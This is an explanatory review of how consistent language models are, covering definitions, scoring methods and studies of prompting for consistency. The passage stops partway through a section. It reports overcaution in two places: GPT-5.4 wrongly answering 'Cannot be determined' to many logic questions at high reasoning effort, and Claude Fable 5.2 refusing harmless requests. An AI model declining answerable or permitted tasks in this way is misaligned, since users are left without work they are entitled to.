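# Can language models be consistent when prompted to be, and what does consistency require of a system that generates text?

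## What does it mean for a language model to be consistent?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model is consistent to the extent that its answers to related questions agree with one another, whether or not the answers are true. Models are often inconsistent. A user who rewords a question, puts it in the negative, asks it again the next day or objects to the answer may get a reply that conflicts with the first one. An obvious remedy is to tell the model to be consistent. Whether that can work depends partly on what "consistent" means, since researchers use the word for several different properties, and partly on how models produce text.

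### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. The user's message is the prompt. The context is all the text the model can read while it produces an answer: the prompt, any instructions from the company that runs the service, the earlier turns of the conversation and any of the reply generated so far. The model uses the context to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the context and repeats the process until it picks a special token that marks the end.

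Suppose a user pastes in a weather report, asks "Will it rain in Leeds on Saturday?" and requests a one-word reply, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" a probability of 0.3. If the software samples the reply at random from those probabilities, two runs give the same answer with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The other 42% of the time, the answers contradict each other, although neither the question nor the model has changed.

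Greedy decoding does away with the draw and always takes the most probable token. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, write this as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the token at step t is the v that maximises

p(v | c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where c is the starting context and the y's are the tokens already chosen. Under greedy decoding the reply about Leeds is "Yes" every time, and the 0.3 for "No" never shows. When a model writes out its reasoning before the answer, each of those tokens goes through the same process, so with sampling a different word early on can lead to a different conclusion. It is therefore more exact to speak of a distribution over possible answers to a prompt than of "the model's answer", and Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, define their measure of consistency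 on such distributions.

### The same question, asked several ways

The simplest test of consistency is to ask a model the same question again. A model has repeat consistency if it gives the same answer every time it gets the same question and weather report. It has paraphrase consistency if its answer stays the same when the question is reworded without changing the meaning, for example as "Should people in Leeds expect rain on Saturday?"

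Logical consistency concerns questions that differ in meaning but whose answers constrain each other. "Will it rain in Leeds on Saturday?" and "Will Leeds stay dry on Saturday?" have opposite answers, so a model that answers "Yes" to both or "No" to both contradicts itself. Rain on Saturday also entails rain at the weekend, so a model contradicts itself if it answers "Yes" about Saturday and "No" to "Will it rain in Leeds this weekend?" Answering "No" about Saturday and "Yes" about the weekend is consistent, because it may rain on Sunday. Answers about quantities must also respect order, so the total rainfall by midnight cannot be less than the total by noon.

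When a model states probabilities instead of answering yes or no, probabilistic coherence requires them to obey the laws of probability. For example, its probabilities for rain and no rain should sum to 1. These stated probabilities are separate from the token probabilities used to sample text. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) measured both in the open model Qwen3.8-27B, using 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. On average, the token probabilities of "yes" for the two halves of a pair summed to about 0.74, below the required 1, while the stated probabilities summed to about 1.05, above it.

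All of these tests can run inside one conversation or across several. Separate conversations, or contexts, share no text unless the user copies it from one to another. Cross-context consistency is agreement among answers from separate contexts. Most researchers measure this kind because they usually send each question on its own. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) gave models the start of a number sequence, such as 7, 11, 15. It asked for the next number in one context and the rule behind the sequence in another, then checked whether the rule produced the number.

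Follow-up consistency applies within a single conversation, where the earlier answer is part of the context. Suppose the model has said "Yes", and the user replies, "Are you sure? I think it will be dry." A follow-up consistent model keeps its answer, because the user has offered no evidence. If the user pastes in a newer forecast that shows the front passing to the south, the model should change its answer. Assessing this kind of consistency therefore requires judging whether the user gave a good reason to change the answer, as well as comparing the two answers.

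### What a contradiction proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave the logical requirements a common form. They wanted a way to find mistakes in answers that nobody can check directly, such as forecasts of distant events. Suppose that some questions x₁, x₂, … stand in a relation P, and that P guarantees a relation Q among their true answers. A model f is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all questions,

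P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

If a model's answers to related questions don't fit together the way correct answers must, at least one of them is wrong. This is detectable even when the correct answers are unknown, but the contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. One contradiction is enough to show that a model is inconsistent, while proving it consistent would require covering every set of related questions. A model that passes many checks may still give wrong answers.

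*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) lists ten such rules for probabilities. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses three, for complements, partitions and nested events. Here are the main rules applied to Leeds.

| Questions | Relation among the questions (P) | Relation among the probabilities (Q) |
|---|---|---|
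| Rain on Saturday, in two wordings | Same meaning | Equal |
| Rain on Saturday; a dry Saturday | Each is the negation of the other | Sum to 1 |
| Rain on Saturday; rain this weekend | The first entails the second | First no greater than second |
| A dry day; light rain; heavy rain | Exactly one must happen | Sum to 1 |

In the second row, for example, a model might give 0.7 for rain and, in another chat, 0.6 for a dry day. These probabilities add up to 1.3 instead of 1. Fluri and colleagues measure the violation as |Pr(A) − (1 − Pr(not A))|, which here is |0.7 − 0.4| = 0.3. Whatever the right probability of rain is, the errors in the two answers add up to at least 0.3, so at least one answer is off by 0.15 or more.

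The inconsistency can also cost money. Someone who treats both numbers as fair prices will pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. Together, the tickets cost £1.30 and pay out £1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book.

Contradictory answers imply an error only if the questions stand in relation P and each has a single right answer. Changing "rain" to "heavy rain" produces a different question, so a different answer to it is not a contradiction. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) give the example of countries that border Greece. "Albania" under one wording and "Bulgaria" under another are both correct, so they left facts of that type out of their consistency score. Bartsch and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately chose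 ambiguous sequences, where several rules fit the same opening numbers. A model can then give an acceptable next number and an acceptable rule that do not match, which makes it inconsistent even though neither answer is wrong.

### Consistency, accuracy and determinism

If every question has one right answer, a model that gets them all right is consistent. But a model can be consistent without being right. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything gives 0.5 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, which sum to 1 as they should, and rewording the question never changes its answer. Its forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella, yet Paleka and colleagues point out that it would pass their negation and paraphrase checks.

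More checks would reveal the problem with this forecaster, since its probabilities for a dry day, light rain and heavy rain sum to 1.5. They would not reveal the problem with a forecaster that ignores the weather report it is given and takes all its probabilities from the long-run weather record for Leeds, because these satisfy every law of probability.

Experiments also show that a system can be consistent without being accurate. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gave the most common answer for each type of fact, such as the same city for every birthplace. It was 100% consistent across rewordings and 23.1% accurate. Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of repairing incoherent forecasts from a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One of them, a language model with no special training for the job, removed every violation of the rules they tested but made the forecasts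 3.98% worse on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened.

A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. This guarantees only repeat consistency. The model can still contradict itself by answering "Yes" both when asked whether a day will be rainy and when asked whether that day will be dry. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of 13 models, used deterministic decoding and still found conflicting answers in up to 47% of its sets of paraphrases.

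Greedy decoding does not ensure determinism. Bartsch and colleagues warn that a commercial model's outputs may still vary because of factors inside the provider's system, and Li and colleagues saw small variations in a model they ran on their own machines. When questions were repeated, Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities were identical in only 75.8% of cases, though the average difference was just 0.005.

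A careful test of consistency measures chance variation between runs separately. Li and colleagues did this for Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, by asking it every question twice. The probabilities Jev gave to a statement and its negation should sum to 1, but the sum was off by 0.064 on average. Chance variation alone would have produced a difference of about 0.013, so it doesn't explain most of Jev's incoherence.

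### One word, several measurements

"Self-consistency" is the term most likely to mislead a newcomer, because it is best known as the name of a method for raising accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many solutions to each problem from a model and took the most common final answer. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. "Majority voting over samples" describes the method better. Voting makes no difference unless the samples disagree, and the user doesn't see the disagreement. The method also doesn't make answers to different questions consistent with each other, so separate votes on "Will it rain?" and "Will it stay dry?" can both come out "Yes".

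Other authors use "self-consistency" for a property of the model. For Chen and colleagues, a self-consistent model gives equivalent responses to equivalent prompts. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses the term for the share of repeated runs that agree, and *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses it for agreement between how a model uses a concept when generating text and how it uses the concept when evaluating text. The meanings of related terms vary too. Wu and colleagues use "cross-contextual consistency" to mean that an answer stays the same when someone puts a neutral sentence before the question.

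*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research from 2019 to 2025 and finds no agreed definition of consistency and no standard way to measure it. Some researchers write a definition to suit their own study, some use a very broad one and some give none. The review sorts the definitions into logical ones, which follow rules such as negation, and informal ones, such as holding to the same moral values across situations. The review itself uses "self-consistency" in one passage to mean stable explanations across similar inputs and in another to mean agreement between a model's reasoning and its final answer.

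Researchers also test consistency in different ways. Some vary the input, and others draw several outputs from one input, though Novikova and colleagues caution that drawing them with a lot of randomness can exaggerate inconsistency. The usual scores may also not capture what people mean by consistency. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in a study with 2,976 participants that existing measures generally matched participants' perceptions of consistency poorly.

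Even for a single pair of forecasts, the measured inconsistency depends on the formula. Suppose one forecaster gives an event and its negation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.89 and 0.01. Each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.1, so the formula of Fluri and colleagues gives both pairs the same score. Paleka and colleagues instead compute the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. This profit is about 0.01 for the first pair and nearly 0.06 for the second, because a gap of 0.1 changes the odds far more when one of the probabilities is close to zero.

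Scores for yes-or-no answers differ mainly in whether they count agreeing pairs or require every version to be correct. Suppose a model answers five wordings of the Leeds question, and it does rain.

| Score | Four "Yes", one "No" | Five "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers correct | 80% | 0% |
| Share of pairs that agree | 60% | 100% |
| All five versions correct | Fails | Fails |

Five answers make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. The four "Yes" answers agree with each other in six pairs, and the "No" disagrees with a "Yes" in the other four. The model in the last column never contradicts itself, but it gets the same all-correct score as the model that does.

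Elazar and colleagues report both kinds of score for BERT-large, an early model that fills in missing words. Its answers agreed in 61.1% of pairs, but it got every wording right for only 29.5% of facts. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses only the strict kind, called "family consistency", which requires correct answers to a base question and four logical reformulations of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of families. The drop is large, but this kind of score falls quickly because one wrong answer fails the whole family. A model that got each version right 90% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would pass only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of families.

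## How consistent are models when nobody asks them to be?

In most tests of consistency, researchers ask a model ordinary questions without mentioning consistency. The results give a baseline for judging the effect of prompting for consistency. Depending on the test, models give consistent answers nearly all the time or hardly ever.

### Repeating the question

People who ask a chatbot for computer security advice usually get much the same advice if they ask again. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) sent 270 such requests from a public collection of real conversations to five models. Each model received each request ten times, in separate contexts and with default settings. Language models then picked out the sentences in each answer that addressed a checklist of points a good answer should cover. Another program compared the ten sets of sentences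 pair by pair and scored how far each set implied the other. The researchers counted a request as consistently answered if the average score was above 0.5.

By that standard, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was consistent on 97.0% of requests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 94.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on 92.2%. Meta's Llama 4 was the most consistent, at 97.4%, but it also gave the worst advice. Its answers averaged 6.71 out of 10 for quality, compared with 8.67 for GPT-5.5.

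The standard is lenient, because a few contradictory pairs out of 45 barely change an average. The contradictions can still matter to users. One question was whether HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, makes a site safe. Claude Opus 4.7 said in one answer that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and a check on the site's domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 for quality.

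Other tests of short answers also find high consistency across repeats, with exceptions. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) asked the two models 15 questions about bird flu 30 times each and found that the meaning of the answers stayed much the same, both across repeats and when the researchers varied the instructions on how to reason. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models predict how particular people would answer two survey questions, ten times per person and with little randomness. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both questions. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other.

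Repeat consistency is much lower on work near the limit of a model's ability. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave models difficult programming tasks in unfamiliar code, with five attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks at least once on 36 tasks, but on all five attempts for only 15. Claude Opus 5.5 did so at least once on 47 tasks and on all five attempts for 9. Claude Opus 5.5 was therefore less consistent, but it could solve more of the tasks for a user able to check several attempts and keep the best.

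A model can also vary more from week to week than a quick test would suggest. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) includes 30 problems with a flaw that makes them unsolvable. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs, but only 12 in a later run. The data can't show whether Anthropic had changed the model behind the service or whether three runs were too few to reveal its normal variation.

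### Rewording the question

*Same Question, Different Answers*, the study of 13 models under deterministic decoding, has the most careful paraphrases. GPT-4.1-mini wrote them, and the researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original, then ran two automatic checks that the meaning had survived. Human annotators judged about 1,250 of the pairs of original and paraphrased questions and agreed with the checks in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. The questions came from two tests of factual knowledge (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two of mathematics (GSM8K and MATH-500). The models are now old or small. Anyone can download nine of them, and the other four are from OpenAI, with GPT-4.1 the strongest of those four.

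The rewording usually changed average accuracy by about 5 percentage points or less, and never by more than 7.3. Many answers could still have changed, as an invented quiz of five questions shows.

| Question | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Right |
| 3 | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Right |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |

The score is the same in both columns, but one of the five answers has changed from right to wrong and another from wrong to right. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, showed a similar pattern on TruthfulQA. It answered 16.9% of the original questions correctly, and its most common result across the paraphrases was also correct for 16.9% of questions. Yet the two results differed on 23% of questions.

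Newer models show the same effect even when the wording stays the same. *CatchBench* (2026) asks models to identify the step at which an AI agent's work went wrong. Claude Opus 5 was run twice and scored 0.452 on both runs but named a different step in 9 of the 126 cases. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score of any model but the most variable results on individual tasks.

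*Same Question, Different Answers* reports conflicts in up to 47% of paraphrase sets, but on factual questions it compares labels ("correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted") rather than the answers themselves. Two different wrong answers therefore count as agreement, while a wrong answer and an "I don't know" count as a conflict. Qwen-3 1.7B had conflicting labels on 47% of SimpleQA sets but answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, so nearly all of its conflicts must have been between wrong answers and declining to answer.

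For mathematics, the 47% may be too low. GPT-4.1 answered 94.0% of the GSM8K questions correctly in their original wording, but only 70.0% correctly in every wording. It therefore answered at least 24% of the questions correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others, yet the main results table lists a conflict rate of 15%. The highest rate in that table, 47.55%, is for the smallest Qwen model on the same test, and figures in the appendix imply that its true rate was about 65%.

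In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem with labels by using multiple-choice questions and recording which option a model chose. They tested 34 models on nearly 53,000 questions, each with five paraphrases. On average, a model chose different options for different wordings of the same question in 15% to 30% of cases, depending on the test.

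Accuracy and consistency were positively correlated among the larger models in that study (0.79) but negatively correlated among the smaller ones (−0.51). Four of the weakest models each had the same accuracy on all six tests, somewhere between 22% and 27%, as would happen if each always picked the same option. That would make them perfectly consistent, like the constant-answer baseline of Elazar and colleagues.

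### Questions that constrain each other

A model that always gives the same answer looks consistent until some of the questions are negative. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 invented insurance disputes, such as whether a satellite navigation unit damaged in a crash counts as a car "accessory". They asked about each dispute in nine ways. Some versions asked whether the customer was covered, some whether they were not covered, and some whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement about the cover. Two versions gave a list of options, in opposite orders.

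The nine versions produced both verdicts in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. A model that answered "yes" to every question and "A" to every list would find the customer covered in five versions and not covered in four. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model, with 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes.

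That explanation doesn't fit GPT-4, the strongest model in the study. Its nine verdicts were unanimous on only 5 disputes, but at least seven of the nine agreed on 125 disputes. A judge who consulted it would usually get the majority verdict, but a lawyer who wanted the other verdict could usually find a wording that produced it.

Several features of this test lower the consistency scores. Purushothama and colleagues read each verdict from the probabilities of the first token, so the models had no chance to reason. Most of the models had little training beyond predicting text. The disputes were also meant to be arguable, and one version asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was not covered, which is hard for people too. But difficult wording explains only part of the inconsistency, because the models were still unanimous in only a third of cases without the four versions that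 most often produced the minority verdict.

Gu and Chen tested models from 2025 and 2026 on questions with clear answers. Their 350 question families cover seven kinds of logic problem. One base question states that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. One reformulation replaces the rule with its contrapositive, that if the ground is not wet, it is not raining. Another asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. A third asks whether the ground is not wet, so the right answer becomes "No".

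As the previous section reported, GPT-5.4-mini got all five versions right in only 60.3% of families. The larger GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed between 86% and 90% of families. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, passed 96.9%. A model can fail a family through plain error rather than inconsistency, but GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of base questions right, so when it failed on a reformulation it had usually contradicted itself.

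Probabilities allow a finer test, because they can disagree by a little. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, checked seven recent models against the law of total probability,

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z).

Here X is an event, and the z's are the possible states of an unknown that affects it. In one item, the event is the closure of a textile plant, and the evidence is reports from several newspapers with different track records. The unknown is whether one paper, the Gazette, is careful or careless. From the information supplied, the Gazette is careful with probability 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure must therefore be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

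Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate context and compared the model's direct answer for P(X) with the one implied by its other answers. The two differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, had the largest gap, equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%. The models mostly followed simpler rules. For example, each model's probabilities for the possible states typically summed to within 0.02 of 1.

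Some of the gap is chance variation between wordings, which Potash estimated by asking a subset of the questions in three ways. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while Gemini's tended to stay on one side of zero for a given question. Averaging several answers would therefore shrink GLM's gaps but would not remove Gemini's. These estimates rest on only 83 cases.

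Larger gaps also went with larger errors in all seven models, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. A user who doesn't know the right answer can therefore treat a large gap as a warning that the model's answer may be wrong.

### The strongest models on easy questions

In the most recent large test, *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 544 prompts with tasks that most people find easy. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, made by changing details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. Each model answered every prompt six times, and the researchers used those answers to estimate how often a model would get all four prompts in a family right four times each.

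The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On the 16-answer standard they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and refusals of harmless requests accounted for a small part of its shortfall.

A fall of this kind is partly arithmetic, because more tries give more chances for an error. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2% of errors had been random, it would have answered correctly 16 times in a row only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its errors were concentrated on the same prompts. It was right on a single try 97.8% of the time and on all four tries for 97.5% of prompts, so its repeat consistency was close to perfect. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

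The results for close variants are harder to interpret, because changing a detail of a prompt can change its correct answer. A wrong answer to one variant therefore doesn't always contradict a right answer to another. Still, the failures don't look like missing abilities. When one of the top 12 models had any failures in a family, they were usually on only one of the four prompts, and the model answered the other three correctly on every try. Different models often failed the same prompt. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Random variation wouldn't produce that pattern, so some variants must be hard for models in general.

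Everyday questions would probably produce higher scores. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, and misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers. On families with no images, the top nine models met the 16-answer standard 83% to 97% of the time. People got 90.8% of the original prompts right, but that score isn't comparable to the models' because each person tried a prompt only once and nobody tried the variants.

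### Why the figures differ

These studies differ too much for their percentages to be ranked. Comparisons within a single study are more useful because most of the design stays fixed while one thing changes.

| What changes | What stays the same | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, in *Same Question, Different Answers* | Original label matches the most common one: 90.9%. Every wording right: 58.5% |
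| Task | GPT-4.1 and the method of paraphrasing, in the same study | Sets with conflicting labels: 7.7% on MATH-500, 29.7% on SimpleQA |
| Rewording | GPT-5.4-mini on logic problems, in Gu and Chen | Base and reformulation both right: 98.7% for passive voice, 72.4% for contrapositives |
| Model | Prompts and scoring, in Kelly and colleagues | 16 out of 16 right: 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 18.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |

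Each of these factors can move a result by 20 points or more. The security study used a lenient metric, identical wording and familiar questions, and found consistency above 89% for every model. The insurance study tested mostly small models and counted answers as consistent only if they agreed across all nine wordings, several of them negative. It found almost no consistency.

Coherence also depends on how the information is presented. When Potash stated every probability in the simpler problems, all seven models were almost perfectly coherent. The largest gaps came from problems that combined several claims and used words such as "usually" instead of numbers.

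### What extra reasoning changes

Some models have a reasoning effort setting that lets the user choose how much reasoning they write before answering. Turning it up is one way to seek more consistency without asking for it. In Gu and Chen's test, doing so raised the share of families that GPT-5.4-mini answered consistently from 60.3% to 85.4%. GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%, but only because large changes cancelled out.

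| Families that GPT-5.4 passed | No reasoning | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation ("it is not the case that it is not true…") | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
| Propositional logic (rules such as "if A, then B") | 86% | 100% |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some", "none") | 92% | 20% |

The other three categories did not change. The collapse on quantifiers came from excessive caution. With high effort, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and it was wrong every time. It became less consistent on these questions as well as less accurate. The 119 answers were spread over 40 families, each containing five versions of a question, so at least 21 of those families must have mixed "Cannot be determined" with a definite answer.

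Other studies also find that the benefit of reasoning depends on the task. With more reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon went from 55.1% to 97.5% on the mathematical and rule-following families of Humanity's First Exam, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on the visual ones. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, reasoning raised the share of MATH-500 problems that Qwen-3 32B solved in every wording from 76.7% to 93.6%. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, the label for the original wording differed from the most common label in 20.5% of cases with reasoning and 15.0% without it. Reasoning seems to help most when a question has steps a model can work through, such as negations to cancel or sums to do. It can't supply a fact the model doesn't know, and it does little to correct a misread picture.

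Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Potash compared different wordings of the same question, and the wordings that led to longer reasoning did not produce more coherent probabilities in any of the seven models.

Prompting the models to reason had even less effect than the effort setting. Gu and Chen told GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini to think step by step about the logical structure of each problem. GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 60.3% of families to 61.7%, a difference that could be due to chance, and GPT-5.4's score did not change.

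## Does telling a model to be consistent make it so?

Gu and Chen's step-by-step prompt told models to reason carefully, but it did not tell them that their answers should agree. A prompt that does ask for agreement can be a bare request or a recipe. A bare request states only the goal. For example, a user who asks about rain in Leeds might add, "Make sure this fits with whatever you tell me in other chats." A recipe gives steps that should produce agreement if the model follows them, such as "Before answering, write down the opposite question, estimate both probabilities and check that they add up to 1."

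The difference matters because a model answering in one context cannot see its answers in the others. Neither a bare request to be consistent nor a recipe supplies those answers, but a recipe can lead the model through similar reasoning each time.

### Asking for answers that match

In 2023, Bartsch and colleagues used their ambiguous number sequences to test whether simply asking a model to be consistent works. The sequence 7, 11, 15 is ambiguous because at least two rules produce it. One is 4x + 3, starting from x = 1, which makes the next number 19. Another starts from x = 2, multiplies x by 3 and combines the result with 3 by "bitwise or", which writes both numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever either has a 1. That rule makes the next number 15 again. Either answer is acceptable if it follows from the rule the model gives in the other context.

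The prompts listed eight types of rule and included worked examples. Under greedy decoding, the number and the rule matched 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 82% for GPT-4. Bartsch and colleagues calculated that models of the same accuracy that picked at random among the valid answers would have matched only 9%, 10% and 15% of the time. A model could produce this large gap without aiming at consistency. If it favours simple rules, it will tend to use "add 4" in both contexts, so its answers will match.

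The researchers then changed the instructions. One pair of prompts asked for matching answers and told the model that the other question would come separately. The prompt for the rule included the sentence "Please choose a function which is consistent with the continuation you will choose." Another pair asked for the most likely number or rule, and a third told the model to choose at random if several would fit. The share of consistent answers hardly changed, although models that could act on these instructions should have been most consistent when asked to match and least consistent when told to choose at random.

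The result for random choices is weaker evidence than it looks, because under greedy decoding an instruction could bring the probabilities of 15 and 19 closer together without changing which one the model outputs.

Asking GPT-4 to make its answers match also could do little to help, because most mismatches involved a wrong rule. With four-number sequences in decimal notation, its two answers didn't match in 28 of every 100 cases, and in 26 of those 28 the rule was wrong. With the same kind of sequence in binary, GPT-4 found far fewer correct rules and its consistency fell to 25%. Telling a model that its rule should also fit a number it gives elsewhere won't help if it can't find a rule that fits the numbers it was given.

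The models were also poor judges of their own consistency. Bartsch and colleagues showed each model a rule and a completed sequence it had produced, and asked whether the two were consistent. The two older models accepted too many pairs, while GPT-4, the most consistent of the three, rejected many pairs that matched.

Even when the chosen answers agreed, other answers remained possible. OpenAI released token probabilities only for text-davinci-003, so the researchers examined that model. A correct number that the model had not chosen was almost always more probable than every incorrect number. When they turned the question about rules into multiple choice, the equivalent comparison held at most 30% of the time.

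Bartsch and colleagues conclude that sampling could produce these other answers. The risk looks small for a typical sequence. The median log probability was about −13.8 for a correct but unchosen number and −20.7 for an incorrect one. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the probabilities are roughly one in a million and one in a billion.

### Asking copies of a model to agree

Asking a model to match an answer in another context gives it a coordination problem. Two people who lose each other in a city and can't phone have the same problem, and they do best by going where each expects the other to go. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 language models on a problem of this kind and is the closest newer test of a bare request.

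Each model was asked to name things from 12 topics, such as a city, a colour or a positive number. It answered each prompt 50 times in separate contexts, with its default level of randomness. The plain prompt just asked for a name. The matching prompt added that another language model was also choosing and that there would be a reward only if both chose the same name.

Two answers from the same model agreed 58% of the time with the plain prompt and 72% with the matching prompt. The rate rose for 12 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it went from 61% to 85%. It stayed at 92% for Gemma 3 27B and fell for the other three, with the largest drop for Claude Sonnet 4, from 89% to 79%.

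These averages probably understate the request's effect. The matching prompt also told models to "think thoroughly", and the plain prompt did not. For the 14 models still available, agreement fell from 57% to 45% when the researchers added those words to the plain prompt. The same models averaged about 73% with the matching prompt, so the request itself seems to have raised agreement by nearly 30 percentage points.

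The matching prompt worked by changing which answers the models gave. When asked for any positive number, they chose the number 1 in 5.8% of cases with the plain prompt and in 78.8% with the matching prompt. Game theorists, following the economist Thomas Schelling, call an answer that stands out in this way a focal point. Instructions could also reduce agreement, which dropped to 27% when the prompt offered the reward for choosing different names.

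This result is more encouraging than that of Bartsch and colleagues, but it applies to questions where any answer is acceptable. A model can switch from 37 to 1 without giving a worse answer. A forecaster that used the same strategy would answer 0.5 to every question. When a question has a right answer, a model has to give consistent answers without becoming less accurate, and the naming game doesn't test that.

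In one version of the game, Ballestero and colleagues told each model that the other player was an identical copy, to test whether knowing that it had to match itself would help. This raised agreement by only 1.7 percentage points, although the models' written reasoning often mentioned the copy. Setting randomness to its minimum also raised agreement, whichever prompt the models received.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that would help different models agree with one another. They used multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and shuffled the options. One prompt told models to choose the option that would stand out most to humans. A second had them work through features that make an option stand out, such as being unique, central or extreme. Neither had much effect.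 A third prompt, which asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, raised agreement among seven open models to the human level or above.

Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's two open models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. Higher settings did not improve agreement, and agreement was sometimes lower. The larger model often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option on the list. Because the order of the options varied, this led to different answers in different contexts.

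### Deriving the opposite question

Fluri and colleagues tested recipes on forecasts of distant events, using versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from March 2023. Their benchmark had four checks:

- **Negation.** There were 175 pairs of a question and its opposite.
- **Paraphrase.** Each of 104 questions came in four wordings. The violation was the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts.
- **Order over time.** Fifty questions asked for a quantity in five different years. The forecast record for the men's 100 metres, for example, should never get slower.
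- **Bayes' rule.** Fifty-one sets of questions concerned two related events, such as a party winning the US presidency (A) and winning the popular vote (B).

Bayes' rule requires that P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A), because each side is the probability that A and B both happen.

Fluri and colleagues scored every violation from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong. For negation and paraphrase, a strong violation is a gap of more than 20 percentage points. The Bayes score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over 0.04 counts as strong, which partly explains why Bayes violations were so common.

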